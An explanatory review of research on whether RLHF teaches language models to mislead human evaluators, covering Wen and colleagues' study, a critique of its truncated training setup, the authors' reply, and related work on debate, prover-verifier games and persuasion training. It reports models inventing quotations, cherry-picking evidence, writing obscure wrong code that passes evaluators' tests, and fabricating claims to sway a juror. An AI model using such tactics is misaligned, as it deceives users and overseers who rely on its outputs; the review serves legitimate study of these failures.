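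There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for coding, so the experimenters instead designed a reward that imitates how people check programs. In a pilot study, people who evaluated programs wrote an average of 2.4 tests for each, usually with simple inputs. The experimenters therefore rewarded a program for passing the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the base model's programs passed most often.

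### Evaluators and their working conditions

The 35 evaluators for question answering were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The 10 evaluators for coding were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 people for question answering and 20 for coding. After a practice round, they dropped those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model, so the final evaluators were probably more reliable than an unscreened group.

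Evaluators had three minutes for each answer. At 250 words a minute, reading an average passage would take about 15 minutes, so most evaluators could not have read all of it. They had ten minutes for each program and could write tests and run the program on them. They did not know which model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Only ratings above 50 percent counted as acceptance, so an "unsure" answer counted as rejection and was scored as right when the output was wrong. False acceptance can therefore rise when evaluators who had been unsure become convinced, even if they had never spotted the mistake.

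Question-answering evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 otherwise. The coding payments depended on confidence:

| Judgment of a program | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fully confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

An evaluator with a 60 percent chance of being right would expect $5.80 from claiming full confidence, $3.20 from claiming 75 percent and $2 from choosing "unsure". The payments reward correct decisions but not honest reports of confidence. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" and warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities.

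The human study covered 250 questions per task. For 200 of them, the base and optimized models were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. For the other 50, only one model was right. The experimenters then reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and overall error for a typical mix of questions.

### Results

Human approval rose in all three setups, while correctness barely changed:

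| Setup | False acceptance rate | Overall error rate | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Question answering, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Coding | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that false acceptance rose by 24.1% for question answering and 18.3% for coding. These are percentage points, and the question-answering figure is for the task-specific reward model. In relative terms, evaluators became about 60 percent more likely to accept a wrong output on both tasks.

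The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so changes in which questions the model gets wrong don't affect the comparison. In question answering, there were only two options, so both models chose the same wrong one, and only their arguments for it differed. In coding, the two wrong programs could have entirely different faults.

The balanced sampling implies roughly 100 such questions per setup, so each rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The base question-answering model's false acceptance rate was 41.0 percent in one comparison and 46.7 percent in the other, which also suggests some noise. The increases of 18 to 24 points are considerably larger than that gap.

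The other figures help to show where the additional errors came from. Accepting a wrong output raises both approval and overall error, whereas rejecting a correct output raises error but lowers approval. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the changes in the table imply the following, in percentage points of all outputs:

| Setup | Change in wrong outputs accepted | Change in correct outputs rejected |
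|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | +10.8 | +4.8 |
| Question answering, general reward model | +8.4 | −1.0 |
| Coding | +14.4 | about 0 |

A two-point change in correctness would shift each of these figures by only one point. Nearly all of the extra error in coding therefore came from evaluators accepting wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators also rejected more correct answers.

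Question-answering evaluators had an error rate above 40 percent on the base model, when guessing would give about 50 percent. ICLR Blogposts reports that the model answered about 52 percent of questions correctly before training with the general reward model and about 50 percent afterwards. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' error rate was 58.5 percent. If about half of those answers were correct, evaluators must have accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

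RLHF also made evaluators more confident in their mistakes. In question answering, they accepted more wrong answers with 100 percent confidence. In coding, the increase was mainly at 75 percent confidence, perhaps because evaluators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

### Were a few evaluators or a lack of effort responsible?

To check whether a few gullible evaluators caused the overall increase, Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two models. The error rate was higher on the optimized model for 71 percent of question-answering evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76 percent with the general one, and 90 percent of coding evaluators. Paired t-tests, which check whether the average increase differs from zero, gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The coding result is the least certain because it rests on only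 ten people. The tests account for variation between evaluators but not between training runs, and a second run might have produced a model that misled people more or less.

Evaluators did not seem to put less effort into judging the optimized model than the base model. In coding, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the optimized model's programs and 540 on the base model's, with a limit of 600. They also wrote slightly more tests for the optimized model's programs, and more varied ones. In question answering, they used the full three minutes for both models, so the time limit could have hidden a difference in how long they wanted to spend.

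### Training on correctness itself

To test whether reinforcement learning makes outputs more convincing regardless of the reward, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Evaluators judged these models' outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, which suggests that the training code could improve a model when the reward was accurate. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and false acceptance increased much less than with the flawed rewards.

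The reweighting model predicts this difference, because a reward that depends only on correctness does not reinforce wrong outputs for being convincing.

The question-answering comparison is harder to interpret than the coding one, however. Training on correctness rewarded only the model's choice of answer, not its argument, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and evaluators often chose "unsure". Because "unsure" counted as rejection, the weak arguments kept false acceptance low. The experiment does not show what would happen with an accurate reward that also encouraged persuasive arguments. In coding, the program is the whole output, and evaluators became more confident and better calibrated after the model was trained on correctness.

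### How the wrong answers changed

Both question-answering models invented evidence, but the optimized model did it more convincingly. In one example, the question was why a doctor could examine a character named Parks, an alien living on Earth, without becoming suspicious. Both models chose the wrong option, that Parks's disguise was too good, and both made up a quotation from the doctor. In the base model's version, the doctor calls Parks a fine specimen of a human being, then makes an ungrammatical remark about whether Parks is human at all. An evaluator rejected this answer because the evidence did not support it. The optimized model put a fluent version of the same quotation into a short account of the examination, and an evaluator accepted it as direct proof.

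The optimized model also picked real quotations from a passage that, on their own, seemed to support a wrong answer. An evaluator would not catch this just by checking that a quotation exists, and would also have to know what the rest of the passage said.

The optimized model also kept to the option it had chosen, while the base model sometimes argued for one option and then the other, which revealed the mistake. Some of the optimized model's arguments still contained faulty causal reasoning, but the faults were harder to see.

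In coding, wrong programs from the base model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Some wrong programs from the optimized model passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. This sometimes happened even when the optimized model's program passed fewer of the official tests than the base model's. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to anticipate the kinds of tests people write.

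The optimized model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many separate paths a program can take. Evaluators often looked first for code that would fail on edge cases, such as by reading past the end of a list. The optimized model made fewer of these obvious mistakes, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests.

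An attempt to detect wrong outputs from the models' internal activations also failed. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that had achieved an AUC of 0.993 on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the RLHF models, the method did little better than guessing. A sleeper agent's activations may reveal whether the trigger is present, but a mistaken model may have no comparable internal sign of its error.

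### A wrong program that passed the evaluators' tests

In one APPS problem, the input is a list of 1s and −1s, and a series of queries that each specify a range of positions in the list. For each query, the program must print 1 if the whole list can be rearranged so that the numbers in that range add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. A correct program only needs to check that the range has an even length and that the list contains enough 1s to fill half the range and enough −1s to fill the other half.

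The base model's program sorts the list and calls a short function named "check" for each query. The function returns 1 if the first and last numbers in the range add up to zero, which is the wrong condition. For the list 1, −1, 1 and a query that covers all three positions, the program prints 1, although three odd numbers can never add up to zero. Evaluators could easily find the mistake because the separate function made the program's logic clear. The program passed 58.3 percent of the official tests.

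The optimized model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the tests, yet it misled the evaluators. It has no helper functions. It sorts the queries by where they end, keeps a running total of the list, and answers the queries inside nested loops and conditions. The evaluators could not easily follow the code, so they wrote their own tests instead, and the program passed them all.

The program also fails on simple inputs. As printed in the paper, it answers 0 to every query that extends to the end of the list. For the list 1, −1 and a query that covers both positions, the correct answer is 1, though 0 is correct for the list 1, 1 and the same query. A small test could have exposed this fault, but the evaluators' tests evidently did not. The program seems to have succeeded because it was hard to read and people tested it lightly.

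### Shared mistakes in coding

In the coding study, human verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the training reward and only 0.49 with correctness. The correlation between different people's verdicts was 0.63. Wen and colleagues conclude that the two simple tests were a good stand-in for human evaluation, and a better one than correctness.

These figures also support the assumption that the reward and the evaluators' judgments had some errors in common. If the two were related only through correctness, passing the simple tests would not make human acceptance more likely among wrong programs or among correct ones. Their correlation would then equal the reward's correlation with correctness multiplied by the evaluators' correlation with correctness, 0.49, so it could not exceed 0.49. The observed correlation was 0.59, which suggests that they were also related in other ways.

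If two evaluators' verdicts had only correctness in common, the correlation between them would be about 0.49², or 0.24. The actual correlation was 0.63, so many of the evaluators' errors were probably persistent.

Some of this agreement may come from differences between the problems, because the correlations combine programs for many problems. For example, evaluators might accept almost any program for a problem they find confusing. Training cannot change the problems, so it could exploit only the shared mistakes that depend on how a program is written.

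### What the results imply about independence

The rise in false acceptance is hard to reconcile with random classification noise, in which raters misjudge every output with the same probability, because changing the model could not then change the false acceptance rate. The rate rose by at least 18 points in every setup, even though it was measured on the same questions and evaluators did not know which model they were judging. Some wrong outputs must have been more convincing than others, and training moved the model toward them.

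But the paper does not test whether errors were independent of correctness on the base model's outputs. That would require the false rejection rate, which the paper does not report separately. A rough estimate is possible from the overall error rate, if the false acceptance rate on questions that both models got wrong also holds for the base model's other wrong outputs. With correctness at about 52 percent in question answering and 35 percent in coding, the approximate levels given by ICLR Blogposts, the estimates for the base models are:

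| Comparison | False acceptance | Estimated false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 41% | 45% |
| Question answering, general reward model | 47% | 35% |
| Coding | 30% | 34% |

The two question-answering rows are for the same base model but differ in which error was more common. The coding rates are close enough to be consistent with independence. None of the estimates for either task is precise enough to establish independence, and the results are equally compatible with errors that already depended somewhat on correctness before RLHF.

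The coding figures do suggest that human approval became less trustworthy. On the same assumptions, and with correctness unchanged, evaluators accepted about 42 percent of the base model's programs, and 54 percent of those were correct. After RLHF, they accepted about 57 percent, and only 41 percent of those were correct. By contrast, programs that passed the weak MBPP tests stayed about as likely to be correct throughout training. An improving model can raise the false acceptance rate by making fewer obvious mistakes, but that explanation does not fit here because the model's correctness barely changed.

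The quality of the base policy also limits how far the size of the effect applies to other models. Before RLHF, the question-answering model had learned to write arguments from only 531 examples, and it sometimes contradicted itself or gave nonsensical evidence. Some of the increase in false acceptance may therefore reflect a general improvement in coherence. A stronger model might already argue coherently for its wrong answers before RLHF, so evaluators would accept more of them at the start and the rate would have less room to rise.

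Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two kinds of task and did not vary the evaluators' ability. They also collected only judgments of whether an output was correct, and evaluators might be harder to mislead if they gave more detailed feedback. They did not vary the time limits either, so the study does not show how much of the increase would remain if evaluators had time to read the whole passage or test a program thoroughly.

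## The re-examination of the RLHF study and the authors' reply

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to extend the study by Wen and colleagues from human feedback to AI feedback. While reproducing its question-answering results, they noticed that the trained models chose the same letter for almost every question. They then found that the training code withheld most of the information a model needed to answer correctly. They posted a critique on the forum LessWrong on December 1, 2025, and ICLR Blogposts published it in 2026. They conclude that the original results are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF, because the training was unrealistic in ways that favored persuasion over correctness.

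### A reward model without the passage

In question answering, neither reward model received the passage while the policy was training. Each scored the policy's answer and argument given only the question and the two options, so neither could check whether a quotation was genuine or whether the passage supported the answer. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the passage.

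Such a reward makes the policy more accurate only if arguments for right options score higher on average than arguments for wrong ones. Without the passage, a reward model can score the right option higher only if something else identifies it, such as a wrong option that is implausible in itself. On other questions it may just as easily score the wrong option higher. But it can score a certain style of argument higher on every question, whichever option the argument defends. Training then steadily strengthens that style and does little to improve correctness.

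A preference for style can come from a pattern that was once informative. In an invented example, writers who know the passages produce equal numbers of arguments for right and wrong answers. Apt quotations appear in 80 percent of the arguments for right answers and 40 percent of those for wrong ones. So an argument with an apt quotation supports the right answer 67 percent of the time, and one without supports it 25 percent of the time. A reward model that uses these percentages as scores is correct on average for these writers.

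Suppose the same reward model scores a policy that guesses the answer and can invent a quotation for either option. The policy's average score is 0.46 if half of its arguments contain quotations. Adding a quotation to every argument raises the score to 0.67, while accuracy stays at 50 percent. Quotations were evidence of correctness only when the writers had read the passage.

### A policy that could only guess

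The policy received only the first 482 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average passage length. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but the code used less than an eighth of that limit.

To estimate the effect, the critics gave GPT-4o the full passage, the cut passage, the question and the two options. GPT-4o first answered from the full passage and was right on 95 percent of the training questions and 92 percent of the validation questions. It then judged that the cut passage did not settle the answer unambiguously for 88.6 percent of the training questions and 86.4 percent of the validation questions. These are one language model's estimates, and an insufficient passage may still contain useful hints. Without such hints, a policy that got every answerable training question right and guessed on the rest would be correct only about 56 percent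 of the time.

When the critics ran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 percent of questions. Even the base model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5 percent of the time, which they had not known. If the right answers are evenly split between the letters, a model that always picks one letter is right half the time, which is close to the original model's accuracy after RLHF.

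A model that always picks the same letter does not use the passage to choose its answer, but training can still make its arguments more convincing. If the models in the human study behaved this way, evaluators were in effect judging arguments for an arbitrary option. Invented evidence would then be unsurprising, because the models usually had no access to the part of the passage containing the real evidence.

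### Cut prompts and short programs

For the coding task, the training code limited both the problem description and the program to 384 tokens. The critics added an end marker to each description and found that the limit cut off the marker in roughly 30 to 35 percent of cases.

A program cut off by the output limit usually fails, so the limit could favor dense code over code with separate helper functions. A policy that is given only part of the problem might also add branches for cases it cannot rule out. Both effects would make programs harder to read, as Wen and colleagues observed after RLHF. The limit may have caused trouble before RLHF too, because some reference solutions were longer than 384 tokens. A base model fine-tuned on truncated solutions could learn to write unfinished programs, and one fine-tuned on full solutions could learn to exceed the limit.

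These faults are less damaging than the ones in question answering. The reward came from running each program on two tests, so it carried some information about correctness, and about two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete. The critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the limits explained most of the effect in coding. Wen and colleagues also report that training on the full set of tests increased false acceptance much less than training on the two simplest tests. If both runs used the same token limits, the limits alone cannot explain that difference.

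### The corrected training run

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated only the question-answering experiment with the general reward model, and they made several changes at once:

- The policy and the reward model both received the full passage.
- Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama 2 7B.
- New prompts told the policy to reason before choosing an answer, whereas the original policy had chosen first and argued afterwards. The reward model also got new instructions, based on earlier research on debate.

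With all of these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose. The critics then kept the new model and prompts but cut the policy's passages again and withheld them from the reward model:

| Access to the passage | Llama 2 and original prompts | Llama 3.1 and new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut for the policy, withheld from the reward model | Reward rose, accuracy fell slightly | Accuracy stayed near chance |
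| Full passage for both | Not tested | Reward rose, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

In the right-hand column, access to the passage made a large difference with the new model and prompts. But the top row does not fit the critics' statement that the missing information was entirely responsible for the original pattern. The information was missing in both of that row's runs, yet reward rose while accuracy fell only with Llama 2 and the original prompts. The missing information was therefore not sufficient to produce the pattern, though it may have been necessary.

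The critics did not test whether the new model or the new prompts changed the result. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, since it depends on a particular model or disappears with slightly more realistic prompts.

A common worry about RLHF is that a model may know more than its rater. The closest test of this would give the passage to the policy but not to the reward model. Neither the original study nor the re-run did this.

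The new prompts also told the policy that a checker would now mark each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model not to trust unverified ones. This discourages invented quotations, one of the main tactics in the original study. If the checker was still active when the critics restored the cuts, its marks gave the reward model some indirect information about the passage.

The disappearance of the original pattern is also weaker evidence than it seems. Accuracy in the original experiment fell by only about two percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from accuracy staying near chance, and Wen and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't require accuracy to fall at all.

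The rise to 72 percent should also be interpreted with some caution. The corrected model started near chance even though it had the whole passage, which the critics attribute mainly to limited fine-tuning before RLHF. On the training curve, accuracy started at 36 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing on two-option questions, and reached 70 percent after 30,000 episodes. During the first 75 steps, more responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so some of the later gain may have come from learning to finish answers in the required format.

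### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues' reply accompanied the first version of the critique. They defend the study by arguing that the misleading behavior was unintended and that the training conditions were realistic.

On intention, they describe the study as a "model organism", a model that researchers build with a known flaw to study its effects. They deliberately used flawed reward models to simulate flawed supervision, but they did not prompt or fine-tune the policy to deceive people, and no reward function explicitly rewarded deception. They object to treating every training setup with an exploitable reward as a deliberate attempt to cause misbehavior, since that would include setups that use ordinary models of human preferences. They also consider the effect on people unintended, because they see the reward models' flaws as sufficiently different from the evaluators' weaknesses.

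On realism, they reply that truncation is common in popular reinforcement learning software, including trlx, which they used. They concede that leading laboratories may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but say many other companies may not. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article. They compare this to earlier studies of debate on QuALITY, in which judges also had less information than the debaters, and say they didn't mean to put the judge at an unfair disadvantage.

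The authors end their reply by calling intention a matter of degree. They stand by their claim that the study shows unintended deception, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line. They also think it is worth studying how details such as truncation affect whether models deceive people.

### Does the reply answer the critique?

The reply is persuasive on intention. A developer could accidentally reward an argument for sounding right, which is different from instructing a model to lie. But the original paper claimed more broadly that misleading behavior emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". A model organism can show that a flaw can cause an effect, but not that the flaw is common in ordinary training.

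The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. The evaluators in the human study had too little time to read the whole passage, but they could read part of it or look for a particular quotation, while the reward models were given none of it. Withholding the passage from the general reward model is especially hard to justify as imitation of human raters, because that model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena users, who wrote their own prompts and could see them in full.

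Judges in the debate studies also had help that these reward models lacked. According to ICLR Blogposts, the judges could use verified quotations, and some heard from an opposing debater. But Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in early experiments with human debaters on QuALITY. Later work found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4.

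Hurried raters also don't justify truncating the passage the policy sees. Withholding information from the reward model imitates weak supervision, but a policy that lacks the information it needs gets answers right mostly by luck. Truncation may well be common, but trlx users set the token limits themselves, and ordinary developers would have good reason to avoid limits that make most training questions unanswerable.

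The critics say the paper never mentions these restrictions. A table in an appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, although the policy received the passage's opening, so readers could not have learned from it that the two models had different access.

### What still stands

Nobody has collected new human ratings or re-run the coding experiment or the question-answering experiment that used the task-specific reward model. The critics expect that reward model to have the same problems, since it was also trained without the passage, but they have not tested this.

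The faults lie in how the experimenters produced the optimized policies, so the original human ratings remain valid measurements of the outputs that evaluators saw. The ratings still show that evaluators' error rates depended on the policy, even if the training was highly unusual.

The question-answering results no longer support the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that an increase of about 24 percentage points is typical. The coding results hold up better. The critique plausibly argues that token limits might account for some of the increase, but the reward was based on two simple tests, which more directly explains why the programs passed people's simple tests.

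The corrected run doesn't show how convincing the improved model's wrong answers were. If people accepted 70.2 percent of them, as they did after the original RLHF with the general reward model, they would accept a wrong answer on about 20 percent of questions, because 28 percent of the answers were wrong. In the original study, people accepted a wrong answer on roughly 22 percent of questions before RLHF and 35 percent after it. Greater accuracy could therefore more than offset the same rise in the share of wrong answers that people accept, but each remaining mistake would still be harder to catch than before RLHF.

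It is also unclear how much the results would vary if the experimenters repeated the training. The critics could do only one run at a time, and each took eight A100 processors about three days. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 training runs of a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles, with rewards only for solving them. The share of puzzles solved ranged from 34 to 49 percent, but the share of failures that the model admitted, which the reward did not cover, ranged from 26 to 90 percent. The variation was smaller with PPO, the algorithm that Wen and colleagues used. Their coding reward did not cover readability either, so one training run is weak evidence that such training generally makes programs harder to read.

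Researchers still rely on the original study. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) calls it the closest prior result and uses its finding that a detector for deliberately misleading models failed on models trained with RLHF. The critique did not re-examine that finding, but if a model never received part of a programming problem, its activations may give the detector no sign that its program is wrong.

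The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback risks creating an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) had already studied that incentive in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained models on simulated user feedback and argue that such training encourages models to manipulate vulnerable users. The critics doubt that the RLHF study shows how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

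### Judges that cannot determine the answer

A rater who lacks the information to judge correctness can reward an answer only for how it sounds and for any clues it contains. Withholding the passage is an extreme case, but raters may also be unable to work out the correct answer from the information they have, or may not try.

Kenton and colleagues studied a judge that received the full question and solution but was weaker than the policy it supervised. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the judge's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising, but accuracy eventually fell and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to correctness. Each reward was the average of eight verdicts, which would have removed much of the error that is redrawn with each verdict but not the error that persists across verdicts.

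Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent when the reward came from known answers. But the critic needed a word limit. In preliminary experiments without one, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer critiques.

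*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes judges that were able to find the answer but did not do so by default. It reports that training a policy to satisfy three AI judges at once raised the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted from 41.2 to 73.3 percent, while accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, not used in the training, accepted 85 percent of the wrong answers, up from 56 percent.

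In a separate test with 128 answers, a judge had to commit to its own answer to the question before judging the policy's. It accepted only 1.2 percent of the wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer while working out its own. This method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, so it offers less protection when the policy is more capable than the judge.

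## Other evidence from human judges and deployed systems

Studies other than Wen and colleagues' have also shown people optimized outputs. An ideal test would ask people to judge wrong outputs from one model before and after training on a reward that nobody designed to deceive. Each of the other studies does part of this. Some use human judges but deliberately optimize the outputs to persuade, while others don't intend persuasion but lack either human judges or an independent measure of quality.

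### Advisers selected for persuasiveness

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues also used. Judges chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one without seeing the story. In consultancy, a language model that had the story argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. In debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers. Software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story's text. The explicit goal was persuasion, so the model wrote 16 versions of each argument and a second model picked the one that seemed most likely to persuade a judge.

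In a study by Khan and colleagues, people were right 60 percent of the time with no help, 78 percent with a consultant and 88 percent with a debate. They saw only arguments already selected for persuasiveness, so the figures don't show how selection changed their accuracy. The study varied the strength of selection only when the judges were language models. A more persuasive consultant made those judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate.

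Consultancy separates persuasiveness from correctness unusually well, because the experimenters decide which answer the consultant defends and selection cannot change it. If a judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, and half of the defended answers are right, the judge's accuracy is

1/2 + (a − b)/2.

The human accuracy of 78 percent therefore implies that people accepted right answers 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Language model judges were 54 percent accurate, which implies a gap of 8 points. Stronger selection narrowed the gap because it helped consultants with wrong answers more than consultants with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already trained the models to argue well for correct answers, so their arguments for incorrect answers had more room to improve.

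In a debate, selection acts on both sides, and the side with the right answer gained more from it. This advantage seems to depend on evidence that the judge can trust. Language model judges were less accurate in both setups without quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody verified the quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

A majority vote over several verdicts from the same language model raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in debates but slightly lowered it in consultancy. In consultancy, the lone adviser apparently led the model to repeat the same errors across verdicts.

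### Solutions trained to be easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to keep a model's solutions easy to check as the model improved. They used grade-school math problems with known answers and models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, a small "verifier" model first learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. A much larger "prover" model was then trained in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned the most reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the sneaky role, it was prompted to introduce a subtle flaw and earned the most reward for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. The next round's verifier trained partly on these solutions, which made it harder to fool.

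In the main human study, 75 contractors judged a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, with 45 seconds for each. Their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round. By the end it matched their accuracy on solutions from before the training, even though the prover had become considerably better at math. The training therefore preserved legibility but did not improve it.

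This result counts against the idea that training against any imperfect grader teaches a model to mislead people. But the helpful role's reward also depended on known answers, which developers often lack when they rely on human ratings.

Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover that was rewarded only for correctness. It became better at math than the helpful prover, but the contractors judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than the ones it wrote before training. It wrote longer solutions that worked through each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. So a rise in judges' errors after training doesn't prove that the training favored outputs that exploit those errors.

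It also doesn't prove that people accepted more wrong solutions. On a balanced set, accuracy falls by 10 percentage points whether people accept 20 points more of the wrong solutions or reject 20 points more of the correct ones. People who can't understand a solution are plausibly at least as likely to reject it as to accept it. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness, false acceptance rose relatively little.

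The choice of problems may also have contributed to the drop. Contractors saw only problems that had both right and wrong sampled solutions. As a prover improves, the problems it still sometimes gets wrong may be harder, and their solutions may be harder to judge. But the helpful prover also improved, and contractors became more accurate at judging its solutions.

The evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker, coming from a pilot in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. Their accuracy started fairly high and declined over the rounds. This suggests that as the verifier became harder to fool, the wrong solutions that still fooled it also became harder for people to catch, so people and the verifier probably shared some weaknesses. However, the participants judged the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because practice or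 fatigue may have affected the results.

The same pilot included a version of the training that more closely resembles RLHF, in which the prover was rewarded only for the verifier's score, regardless of correctness. Each round continued until fewer than 20 percent of the prover's solutions were correct. People's accuracy in judging the solutions did not differ significantly across three rounds. But all of these solutions came from the ends of rounds, after heavy optimization. The comparison therefore shows whether a more robust verifier led to more legible solutions, but not whether optimization had made them harder to judge than the base policy's.

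### Training on a listener's beliefs

Models can also be rewarded directly for persuasion. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger language model. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction. The experimenters intended the models to persuade but never told them to invent evidence.

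The smaller of the two main models initially raised a skeptical juror's probability of conviction from 10 percent to about 59 percent, and after 100 training steps it raised it to about 96 percent. Over those steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also fabricated more in two settings they had not trained on, house viewings and nutrition.

The fabrications did not become subtler during training. When Wei and colleagues asked one fixed version of a model whether the claims were true, it recognized a larger share of the falsehoods from late in training than from early on. The same model played the juror, so it could identify invented claims when auditing the arguments and still move toward conviction when judging the case. Training mainly increased the number of falsehoods in this experiment, whereas Wen and colleagues described fabricated evidence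 that had become more convincing.

After adjusting for differences between cases, Wei and colleagues found that misrepresentation, pressure to change one's belief and false information were among the techniques most closely associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward also favored some honest techniques, since logical argument was associated with larger shifts too. A reward based on belief alone does not distinguish between these techniques, so training increases whichever one is easiest for the model to use.

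Penalizing the models for each manipulative or dishonest technique reduced the number they used by 55 to 57 percent over 200 steps, but also made them somewhat less persuasive. Training the models to recognize fabrications made them nearly perfect at it but hardly changed how often they used such techniques.

Simulated jurors may be easier or harder to sway than people. The study also has no known correct verdict, so a juror who moves toward conviction may be moving toward the truth. Fabricated evidence is a poor reason to change one's mind, but counting fabrications does not measure how often jurors reach the wrong conclusion.

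*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion in 835 US participants, who were assigned to five groups. Participants stated an opinion on ten political questions, read a text about each and stated their opinion again. One group read neutral texts, another read texts by GPT-4, and the other three read texts from successive versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers had trained this model first on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing requests for persuasive writing, then on examples of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which the one that had changed people's minds more was marked as preferred.

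| Texts from | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral source | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| Llama after training on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Llama after preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments clearly made the model more persuasive (d = 0.30, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Preference training, the step closest to RLHF, added almost nothing (d = 0.03). This weakly suggests that optimizing for human reactions need not make a model more persuasive. But the difference in averages was 0.007, with a 95 percent margin of about ±0.05, so preference training could have added most of what the previous step did. I calculated that margin from the reported averages and spreads. The preference pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the previous step, so the model had less left to learn.

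These figures measure changes in opinion rather than errors, because participants considered questions with no agreed correct answer, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. The finding that GPT-4's personalized texts were no more persuasive than neutral text also conflicts with earlier work.

### Surface features that people do and don't reward

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for mistakes that reward models make and people don't. They had a language model write pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the preferences of reward models and AI judges.

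Averaged across the five features, the amount of a feature in an answer had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. Reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15 percent of the pairs for lists. Training a model to score well on these reward models would therefore probably make its answers vaguer and add jargon, which people would tend to dislike. More list formatting would be more likely to raise human approval along with the reward score.

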